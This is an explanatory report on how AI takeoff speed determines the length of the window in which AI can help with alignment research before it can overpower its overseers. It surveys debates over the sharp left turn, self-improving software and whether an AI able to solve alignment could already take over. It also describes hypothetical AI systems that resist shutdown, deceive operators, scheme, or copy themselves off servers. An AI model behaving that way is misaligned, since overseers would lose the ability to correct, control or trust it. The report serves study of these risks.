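# How takeoff speed determines the length of the alignment research window

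## What the window is and how takeoff speed sets its length

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes work on the goals a system acquires in training and on ways to oversee and monitor the system once it is running. People have done most of this research so far, with a growing amount of help from AI. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists jobs that models already do, such as grading other models' outputs during training, labeling the internal components of neural networks, and searching other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on a task. Some developers want AI to do the whole job, from proposing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI's former superalignment team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing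 power.

A plan to use AI for alignment research has a timing problem. The AI must be good enough to do useful research but not yet able to overpower its supervisors, because until the research succeeds nobody can be confident that it would choose not to. The alignment research window opens when AI becomes very useful for this research and closes when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe despite precautions. Its length depends heavily on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

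### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith's case against leaving alignment research to people, which would avoid the timing problem, rests on two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which then does the next round of building better and faster. In the safety loop, developers use AI that they can already use safely to develop methods for building stronger systems without losing control of them, to measure how risky the next step is, and to improve their means of holding back when a step is too risky. Success lets them use a stronger system safely, and that system is more help with the same work.

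Carlsmith describes each developer as having a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built so far) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build and use safely). Trouble starts when the frontier moves outside the range. A developer can prevent that by expanding the range faster than the frontier advances, or by holding the frontier back. But if it holds the frontier back, the AI labour available for safety work also stops getting stronger.

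The case for using AI labour in alignment research is that developers will soon be able to put enormous quantities of it into improving capabilities. If alignment research has to run at the speed of human researchers, frontier capabilities will move beyond the range unless everyone agrees to a long halt, and Carlsmith is pessimistic about long halts. Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom he quotes, object that getting trustworthy work out of AI requires alignment first. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, held that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave technical alignment to the smarter humans who result. Carlsmith puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who would give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

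Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety work but has no workable way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in force. This report calls that range the band. The window is the time AI spends inside the band, so even a wide band can make for a short window if AI moves through it quickly.

Both edges of the band depend on more than the AI itself. The lower edge depends on whether developers can get the system to do its best work on safety, and it may differ between kinds of help. Carlsmith suggests that AI might become useful for negotiating agreements between rivals before it becomes useful for alignment research. The upper edge depends on precautions. Better cybersecurity makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out of a developer's servers, and better monitoring makes it harder for a rogue system to operate unnoticed, so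 both raise the upper edge. AI labour can help build these defences, so work done early in the window can lengthen the rest of it.

AI can continue doing alignment research past the window's upper edge, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to. Continuing there means betting that earlier alignment work has already succeeded. Carlsmith also doubts whether the sweet spot exists, or will last long enough to matter.

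### Length as distance over speed

Suppose that a single number C measures capability, and that v(C) is the rate at which capability rises when it stands at C. Crossing a small step dC takes a time of dC divided by v(C). Adding up the steps from the point where AI becomes useful, U, to the point where it becomes dangerous, D, gives the length of the window:

T = ∫ dC / v(C), taken from C = U to C = D

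The window's length depends on how wide the band is and how fast AI crosses it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated the duration of a different stretch of AI progress the same way, as roughly distance divided by average speed.

The formula makes two simplifications. First, it treats capability as a single number, though an AI might become good at breaking into computers well before it becomes good at research, or the reverse. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay who disliked much of its framework still accepted a single dimension as reasonable for a toy model. Second, the formula assumes that capability passes through the values between U and D instead of jumping from below U to above D. Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption, "approximate continuity", in its published approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning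 AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work). Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote that approach, discussed its assumptions with Filan (2025) in *45*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

C needs a unit before it can be given a value. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with half the computing power, the developer's effective compute has doubled with no new chips. Doublings are a convenient unit because AI inputs tend to grow multiplicatively.

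Nobody has measured the width of the band. For illustration, this report uses a reference band equal to one year of progress at the recent pace, assumed to be four doublings of effective compute, two from more compute and two from better software. AI would cross this band in 12 months at the recent pace, 6 months at twice that pace, and about 5 weeks at ten times that pace.

The width of the band matters as much as the speed at which AI crosses it. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that going from AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would take a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or about 13 doublings, though he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible. That distance is not the band itself, but it gives a rough idea of how wide such distances might be.

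| Width of the band | Today's pace | Twice the pace | Ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 6 months | 3 months | about 2½ weeks |
| 4 doublings (reference band) | 12 months | 6 months | about 5 weeks |
| 13 doublings | about 39 months | about 20 months | about 4 months |

A constant speed is the simplest case, but progress will probably accelerate, since AI that gets better at research should speed up research. Suppose that AI crosses the four doublings of the reference band at one, two, four and eight times today's pace in turn. The doublings take 3 months, 6½ weeks, 3 weeks and 11 days, or about 5.6 months in total, and the first takes more than half of that time. Dividing the band by the simple average of the four speeds gives 3.2 months, which is too short because AI spends far more time at the slow speeds than at the fast ones.

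This is a problem for the plan, because the AI systems at the top of the band are the best alignment researchers that anyone can use with little risk, and in the example they are available for only a week and a half. But a week and a half of their work may be worth months of their predecessors'. For this reason, *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, which came out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme, proposes measuring takeoff by how much alignment work humanity can do between the two milestones, instead of by calendar time. If new tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do a great deal in a short interval. The proposal is sensible in principle but hard to apply. As one reader replied, nobody knows how much work alignment needs or how much researchers could do in a crisis, and anyone that uncertain will simply want more calendar time. Researchers can also estimate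 calendar time, and some of the work, such as persuading a company's board to delay a launch, will not go a hundred times faster.

### What people have meant by takeoff speed

Much of the literature relevant to the window is about takeoff, a word writers have used for different intervals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his fast takeoff minutes to days.

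Bostrom's interval and the window probably begin close together, because AI would become very useful for alignment research at roughly human-level research ability. But AI might well be able to defeat human precautions long before it is radically superintelligent, in which case the window would close partway through Bostrom's takeoff. His figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the window's length than to an estimate of it. A takeoff of minutes to days rules out a useful window, but a ten-year takeoff does not determine how long the window is.

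Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a different test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring upheaval. Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output for cases where it doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

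Christiano's test concerns the order of two events in the world economy. Neither has a fixed relation to the points where the window opens and closes, so the test does not identify the window. A four-year doubling of output could end before AI is much use for alignment research, or it could never happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the second possibility in his published 2021 exchange with Christiano. He thought the most likely outcome was that output would keep growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, partly because regulation and institutional delay keep even very capable AI from affecting the growth figures. Someone who accepts his account of the delays can still believe in a window of a year or more, but it would not show up in economic data.

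In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, how fast AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, how fast its effects on the world grow. If people succeed in aligning AI, he expects impact takeoff to lag behind. AI might take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, while businesses might take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for nearly all of them. The length of the window depends on capabilities takeoff, so slow adoption lengthens it only by slowing the flow of money back into AI.

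Davidson's own interval, from 20% to 100% of tasks, is closer to the window than either of the others. He thought that AI would be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, and that AI able to replace all human cognitive work very likely could. On those guesses, the window closes late in the interval. His median for the whole interval was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 20% chance of more than ten years. He guessed that the step from AGI to superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's takeoff, would take less than a year. His estimate for takeoff is therefore either three years or under a year, depending on which interval is meant. He stressed in 2023 that these probabilities were not robust.

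Takeoff speed also affects who does alignment research. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker commercial systems, and the companies selling those systems assign many people to them. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did years earlier, and the small community that already worries about it does most of the research. So a short window would probably also open with fewer people ready to do the research. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the related claim that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

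### What moves the speed

Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as optimisation power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he expected this effort to climb steeply after the crossover, the point at which the AI itself supplies most of it. One objection in the summary is that the chapter doesn't indicate the scale of that climb or where the crossover lies. Later work tries to estimate the scale by examining the inputs to AI progress one at a time.

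Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model. Developers raise it by spending more and buying better chips. Experiment compute is the computing power they use to test ideas, often on smaller models, before committing to a large training run. Research labour is the work of thinking up those ideas, writing the code and interpreting the results. Research labour and experiment compute together produce software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that turn computing power into capability. Better software gets more out of every chip, which raises effective compute. In Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, computing power per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

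AI can expand research labour much faster than anyone can expand the stock of chips. Making more chips requires factories and suppliers, while a developer can add AI researchers just by running more copies of a model on chips it already has, although those chips are then unavailable for experiments. Davidson expected AGI to multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

The speed-up starts before AI can do everything. Davidson guessed that progress would be about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research automated, and about 1.8 times as fast with 40% automated. A simple calculation gives similar figures. If AI takes over a fifth of the work at negligible cost, people can put all their time into the other four fifths, and the work goes 1.25 times as fast. In his simulations, this kind of automation shortened the interval from 20% to 100% by a factor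 of about 2.5.

Faster software improvement speeds up overall progress less than proportionally, because half of the progress in the reference band comes from more compute. If AI made software improve ten times as fast while compute kept growing at its current rate, a year would bring 20 doublings from software and 2 from compute, which is 5.5 times today's pace. The window would last about nine and a half weeks, nearly twice the 5 weeks it would last if software and compute both sped up tenfold. Software alone would have to improve 19 times as fast to shorten the window to 5 weeks.

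AI could eventually speed up hardware progress as well. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software from one that also includes chip technology and one that includes the whole industrial base behind AI. The software loop is the most likely to raise v while AI is still inside the band, because it is the only one that can run without new equipment.

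People disagree about the window's length because they hold different beliefs about the band and the speed of crossing it. Some expect no safe window, either because capability will jump or because AI will become useful and dangerous at the same point. Others expect AI-written software improvements to speed up further improvements and carry AI through the band in months. Those who think chips, experiments and hardware will hold research back expect the crossing to take years. Some treat the length as partly a choice, since a developer with a lead over its rivals can slow down inside the band. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses this kind of capability restraint at length.

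## The view that sudden capability gains leave no safe window

Some of the people who have worried longest about advanced AI expect no usable window. The best known are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They make two independent claims. The first is that an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to take over. The second is that AI will go from harmless to dangerous so suddenly that little work will get done in between.

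Carlsmith describes a "no sweet spot view", on which AI is never able to help much with alignment research without also being able to disempower humanity. If this view is right, the window has zero length at any speed of progress. The ability to disempower humanity might even come first, which would leave a period when AI is dangerous and not yet much help. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that a sweet spot exists but is too narrow given how fast AI crosses it. That risk depends partly on how much developers can slow down if they try.

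An increase in speed would have to be extreme to eliminate the safe window on its own. To cross the reference band in a week, AI would have to progress 52 times as fast as it has recently. If compute kept growing at its current rate, software would have to improve about 100 times as fast. A narrow band makes the window short even without acceleration. At today's pace, AI would cross a band a quarter of a doubling wide in about three weeks. Most people who expect sudden gains have something like this in mind. They expect a small step in training to take AI from modestly useful to very dangerous, which doesn't require chips or algorithms to improve unusually fast.

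### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gave this expectation its usual name, the "sharp left turn". Soares guesses that at some point one team will train an AI whose abilities generalise to problems far from anything in its training, and that it will become good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He thinks it probably won't need special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without evolution first selecting for good rocket engineers.

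He then argues that the system's alignment will not generalise along with its abilities. He imagines a company, OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities take off. Its reasoning skills still work in its new situation, but it loses its willingness to let the operators shut it down. It starts wanting to stay running, and to deceive the operators when that helps.

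Soares attributes the difference to what training rewards. Many different tasks teach the same ways of thinking accurately and usefully, because they share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies whenever people pool and share apples. Systems that improve at almost any task therefore learn similar methods. But those methods serve any goal, and nothing comparable leads systems to adopt the goals their developers intended. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Training can correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every tested case and differs elsewhere produces no error to correct. Better reasoning can also undermine alignment that seemed to work, because a system can recognise that staying running would help it achieve almost any goal.

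If this is right, developers can learn little about systems after the turn from alignment research on earlier ones. Soares expects the earlier systems to keep improving on alignment tests and to give a false sense of security. Developers could therefore have plenty of competent AI labour during the window and still gain nothing from it, because that labour would go into methods that stop working when people most need them. They would need a method that keeps a system aligned through the turn or aligns it afterwards.

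Soares thinks the turn could happen through AI improving itself, but that it doesn't have to, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. He expects that humanity would probably kill itself by accident "within a few years" of having AGI, unless someone used it to end the danger. People could therefore have powerful AI for some years, but on his account nobody would know how to direct it.

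He admits that little evidence can count against this argument before the turn comes, and says sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He would update on a better technical understanding of intelligence, or on AI passing certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he can't say in advance which thresholds. The lack of a turn so far is therefore only weak evidence against his view.

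Some researchers who take the possibility of a sudden capability gain seriously have proposed finding a model with good goals beforehand, making sure it understands its own situation, and relying on it to protect those goals as it grows more capable. A critic replied that the plan could fail even if the model kept its goals. The model could stop doing what people want because, with more options, it would have better ways to achieve those goals.

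### The evolution analogy and its critics

Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Our ancestors knew nothing about fitness, but in their surroundings, eating when hungry and having sex because it felt good were enough to promote it. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Their abilities generalised to landing on the moon, but the behaviour that had served fitness no longer reliably did so.

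The analogy with natural selection also supports the claim that capability gains will be sudden. People often tell Soares that before a small team could build an AI able to kill everyone, some larger body, such as a state, would have a slightly worse one and would stop any single system from taking control of the future. He answers that natural selection worked continuously and still produced one species that broke the trend: humans, whose machines let them far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

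Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) likewise holds that AI with human-level generality would quickly lead to superintelligence, and that in some fields AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. These cases are good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point. They are weaker evidence about the speed of progress in research. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could generate its own practice games and score them perfectly, but an AI working on alignment has no such way to score its work.

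Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2023 that the human case is no evidence about AI, because the jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and only their genes are passed on. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. On Pope's account, humans took off because culture began to preserve learning that had almost all been lost before. AI developers do not run billions of learning steps in each of millions of small models and then delete the results, so a new system could not make a gain of that size by preserving them.

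Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI comes to do most AI research or because it gathers its own training data very quickly. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and to let developers run experiments along the way. He also expects alignment methods to survive. He listed eight of them, including training on people's ratings of a model's answers, alongside eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expected no advance to interfere catastrophically with any method. His main exception was research on the internal workings of models, which may have to start again when the architecture changes. Pope was relying on judgement, not an experiment, and the advances he listed were things like better scaling recipes and cheaper training. His comparison is reassuring if progress continues in such steps, but it is weak evidence about the broad leap that Soares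 describes.

One reader objected that culture explains only one of the human jumps. Human capabilities jumped again much later, once enough modern humans were living together. This might mean that intelligence itself tends to produce sudden gains.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tries to reconcile the two sides in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks Pope explains only how humans generate and pass on ideas, and that progress also requires people to select the good ideas and keep building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In early 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, and that the people using them supplied the missing judgement.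 He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the arrival of AI that can do the whole process, in any field, without people.

Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imagined designer who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be genetically fit. She gives them a taste for sweet food, an aversion to pain and so on, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she comes back, people are eating ice cream, playing video games and taking drugs that change the appetites she designed. The drives are still there, but the humans have built a world she never tested them in. Byrnes expects that an AI that keeps inventing new options for itself could surprise its developers in the same way, even if they chose its drives with care. He grants that there is an important difference, since developers can supervise their systems and Ev never checked on the humans during those 100,000 years.

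Pope and another critic, Beren Millidge, hold that alignment generalises further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to bring it about. A person can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one, and an AI could learn that preference long before it acquired the skill. Byrnes thinks this works if the AI is robustly motivated to be helpful, but he doubts the motivation would survive repeated upheavals in the AI's ideas and options, especially if the AI works without people checking each step.

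That doubt leads Byrnes to object to AI-run alignment research. He accepts that better tools might make human researchers 50% more productive. But he does not think a tenfold gain, or the full replacement of researchers, is possible until AI can learn on its own without limit, and by then it is dangerous. He calls relying on AI to do the research "a chicken-and-egg error". Still, he would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to squander that time. Most of his pessimism is therefore compatible with a window of some length, but he denies that the AI available during it would be much more than a good tool.

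### Whether an AI that could solve alignment could already take over

The claim that the safe window has zero width does not depend on a treacherous turn. Joe Rogero made this claim in 2025 in reply to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work from AI systems that people can't fully trust. Greenblatt imagined AI that outperforms top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields, and that is almost perfectly aligned with the company that built it. The company has about 3 million years of AI labour per calendar year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed. If a fifth of that labour goes to alignment, the company gets 600,000 labour-years a year, equivalent to about 12,000 researchers who each do 50 years of work in a year. Greenblatt estimated that in two months they would do what 10,000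 top experts do in about eight years. He concluded that anyone who still expects disaster must think that takeoff is very fast or that alignment is very difficult.

Rogero objected that AI with those abilities, at that speed and in that many copies, might already be able to take over the world. Weaker AI might be enough, but he thinks any AI smart enough to solve alignment would probably be smart enough to wonder why it should. Instructions always contain conflicts and trade-offs, and an AI that asked a person about each one would never get anything done. A useful AI must therefore be good at reconciling competing values, which would presumably make it good at examining its own. Since its job would also involve spending years of subjective time thinking about the motives of AI systems, it would very likely discover that its goals differ from its makers'.

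He doesn't rule out a level of capability at which AI can solve alignment but can neither defeat humanity nor design a successor that can. He thinks it would be a small target that current tools can't safely hit, and that leading labs would "blow right past it" anyway. The rest of his argument doesn't rely on this prediction about labs.

One commenter answered that an AI's awareness of its own misalignment need not stop people from getting work out of it. Greenblatt replied that Rogero had assumed the AI would be misaligned. Greenblatt's aim is to align systems only just capable enough to do the research in people's place, which should be much easier than aligning vastly superhuman ones. Such a system would need to pursue its developers' aims reliably while doing safety research, including work that is hard to check, but it would not need to share human values in full. Weaker AI could help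 people reach that point by adding labour. He conceded that nobody could fully automate safety research with AI too weak to rebel, because handing over everything would itself give the AI the power to take over, but he expected a good deal of help short of full automation.

If people only need to align the first system that can take over the research, rather than solve the whole problem themselves, a much shorter window or much weaker AI may be enough. In a separate exchange, Greenblatt called it plausible that AI would be very helpful for safety work for at least six months to a year. He also estimated a chance of perhaps 40% that AI capable of taking over the research would scheme by default, pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Given that estimate, handing over the research without further alignment work would be reckless.

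Rogero replied that if developers knew how to make a powerful system without misaligned goals, they would not need it to solve alignment. He also thinks that partial alignment makes greater capabilities basically no safer until the problem is very nearly solved. This second claim is their main point of disagreement. If partial alignment does help, work by weak AI makes the next system safer and the band has some width; otherwise, that work achieves little. Neither proposed an experiment that would settle the question.

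Yudkowsky and Soares side with Rogero in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish a weak plan, in which AI helps people see whether a model is aligned, from a strong plan, in which AI does all the alignment work. They accept that a fairly unintelligent AI could help people understand the insides of models, but compare the weak plan to designing a safe nuclear reactor by learning what happens inside atoms. The review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, whose title abbreviates the book's, calls the comparison misleading because it rests on probably mistaken beliefs about what innovations safety needs.

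They object that the strong plan needs an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, which nobody should build or trust before solving alignment. A merely human-level AI, if honest, would answer that it couldn't do the job. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they add that developers have no ground truth for training an AI only in alignment, and no way to check whether its proposals would work. That problem would remain even if the AI were harmless. Carlsmith lists this difficulty separately, as a case where people have time to use the sweet spot but can't get good work out of it. Kokotajlo's team described such a case in a 2025 scenario, in which a model more or less tries to align its successor but fails, partly because it can't tell success from failure.

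Yudkowsky and Soares are also sceptical of using dangerous AI only for harmless-looking jobs. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* they recall hearing senior figures in AI suggest that a persuasive system could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development, which seemed safe because the system would only need to talk. They answer that an action can look benign and still require dangerous abilities. For example, an AI that could persuade the world's governments could presumably persuade its operators too.

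One critic of the book argued that it would be enough to trust AI with research tasks that take a person a year, and that nobody needs an AI better than the geniuses. Those systems would align a slightly more capable generation, which would align the next, so no system would have to align one far more capable than itself. A reader pointed out that small risks compound along the chain. If each step has a 98% chance of preserving alignment, 34 steps have only about an even chance. The chain also still needs an aligned system to start it. Others add that enough weaker systems working together are, for this purpose, one superhuman system. If they can produce that much difficult work quickly, people face the original problem again.

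Much of this depends on what kind of work alignment is. A commenter on Rogero's essay compared it to an excavation where nobody knows what lies below the surface. If it is all sand, many ordinary workers can dig it out, and large numbers of roughly human-level AI researchers would be very useful. If there is bedrock under the sand, only a few brilliant insights will get through, and an AI that could supply them may already be dangerous. The commenter thought sand over bedrock more likely, in which case AI could do useful work well before it became dangerous but still leave the hardest part undone.

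### How much depends on sudden gains

Most of these premises would be just as true or false in a takeoff lasting ten years.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Does it need sudden gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving alignment takes more ability than the best human researchers have | Yudkowsky and Soares | No |
| AI that able could defeat human precautions | Rogero, Yudkowsky and Soares | No |
| Such an AI would notice that its goals differ from its makers' | Rogero | No |
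| Nobody can check AI's alignment proposals | Yudkowsky and Soares | No, though slow progress gives people time to learn how |
| Alignment in weaker systems fails in more general ones | Soares, Byrnes | No, but slow progress lets people see it fail |
| Abilities in many fields leap at about the same time | Soares | Yes |
| Labs won't stop inside the sweet spot | Rogero | Partly, since slow progress gives them more chances to stop |

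Soares's conclusion depends more on sudden capability gains than his premises do. If alignment failed to carry over to more general systems, but generality arrived over three years, researchers would see a method weaken from one model to the next while the models were still too limited to do much harm, and could use each model to work on the failure. He would answer that the worst failures might stay hidden, because a system able to deceive its operators may give them no warning. That answer would hold at any speed, but it relies on deception, and without deception his argument against a safe window requires a sudden gain in capability.

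*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly makes the case for gradual progress. It argues that if advances are continuous, people have more than one chance to get alignment right, and they will see many accidents before AI is intelligent and misaligned enough, and has enough unmonitored power, to kill everyone. It also objects that no evidence from today's systems could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, because they expect none of it to apply to systems that could take over.

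But continuity doesn't fully answer them. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, and the methods for aligning it must work without having been tested under those conditions. Slow progress makes that system more like its predecessor, which helps only if the two are alike in the respects that matter. A comment on the non-review argues that they might be, much as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The commenter's point was that an abstract argument can't show that this is a case where a method fails to carry over, but such an argument can't show the reverse either. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, judges its thesis unproven and thinks it depends partly on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

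Of the two claims, a slow takeoff therefore leaves only the zero-width claim untouched, but that claim is more fragile in another respect. Its defenders usually place the lower edge of the band at AI that can solve alignment by itself, or nearly so. If AI becomes very useful well before that, the band has some width even if they are right about the upper edge. They must also hold that no achievable security or monitoring would give the band any width. Carlsmith calls the sweet spot a natural place to use a limited capacity for restraint, because researchers would have strong AI help during the extra time. If the band has no width, pausing at that point has no advantage over pausing earlier and leaves people with a more dangerous system, which is why MIRI's leaders would rather stop sooner.

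## The view that AI-written software improvements would cut the window to months

People can accept that AI will become useful for alignment research well before it becomes dangerous, and that its abilities will rise smoothly, but still expect a short window. They argue that AI will speed up its own development so much that it will go from useful to dangerous in months.

### How the loop works

The argument rests on a software-only feedback loop, in which better software lets a developer run more, faster or more capable copies of an AI on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, each improvement adds to the research labor available to find the next one. The loop's effect depends on whether this growth in labor outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

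Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses a toy example to show when software progress speeds up and when it fizzles out. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need 3 months for the next doubling, four researchers need 4.5 months for the one after, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and any number of them takes less than 8 months in total. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up whenever the number of papers needed grows by less than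 a factor of two.

The AI workforce would probably be large from the start, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and a developer can use its training chips to run many copies. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier system, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first AI able to do all the research might need a lot of computing power to run, though. If it needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expected software improvements to reduce the computing power needed soon afterwards. Their rough guess was that software efficiency, which they estimated was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or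 two.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a standard equation for technologies in which ideas get harder to find. Applied to AI software, with the stock of chips fixed, it is:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency and L is research labour, in units chosen so that no constant is needed. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

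g = L^λ / A^β

While people do the research, L grows through hiring. For g to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of labour goes with λ/β doublings of software. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort doubles software efficiency twice.

When AI takes over the research, labour stops depending on hiring. The number of researchers the chips can run is proportional to software efficiency, so L can be replaced by A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. At exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a constant rate. Below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before. The ratio between one doubling time and the last is

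2^(λ(1/r − 1))

With λ = 1 and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, while with r = 3 each takes 37% less time. Eth and Davidson worked through both cases, assuming the first doubling took one month. At r = 0.7, software capacity still grew about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which they thought might be comparable to the yearly improvement of the best systems at the time, including gains from hardware. At r = 3, doublings soon took less than a week.

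Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software in a finite time whenever r is above 1. That can't happen, because there must be a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit.

### How long the reference band takes

The equation can be applied to the reference band of four doublings of effective compute, which must all come from software if compute is fixed. If software doubles every 6 months before automation, crossing the band would take 24 months without help from AI. If λ is 1 and software progress becomes five times as fast when AI takes over the research, the first doubling takes 1.2 months. Nobody has measured a speed-up from full automation, and the simplification λ = 1 exaggerates the effect of r in both directions.

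At r = 1.4, the four doublings take 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 months, or about 3.7 months in all. The total is 4.8 months at r = 1 and 7.9 months at r = 0.7. If automation only doubles the speed of software progress, the three totals become 9.1, 12 and 19.8 months. The table also shows the 13-doubling band based on Davidson's 2023 guess.

| Band | Initial speed-up | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
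| 4 doublings (reference band) | Fivefold | 3.7 months | 4.8 months | 7.9 months |
| 4 doublings (reference band) | Twofold | 9.1 months | 12 months | 19.8 months |
| 13 doublings | Fivefold | 6.2 months | 15.6 months | 13.5 years |
| 13 doublings | Twofold | 15.4 months | 39 months | 34 years |

A loop that starts with a fivefold speed-up and then fizzles crosses the reference band in 7.9 months, while an explosive loop that starts with a twofold speed-up takes 9.1 months. The initial speed-up shortens every doubling by the same factor, whereas r only affects how long each doubling takes relative to the one before. That effect compounds little over four doublings, but over 13, lowering r from 1.4 to 0.7 lengthens the crossing from half a year to more than a decade.

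The debate about AI improving itself has mostly been about whether r is above 1, because that determines whether AI ends up vastly superhuman. The initial speed-up can matter more for the length of a narrow window. A developer that learns its self-improvement loop is slowing may still have only months. With r = 0.7 and a fivefold initial speed-up, software is still improving at twice today's rate when AI reaches the top of the band.

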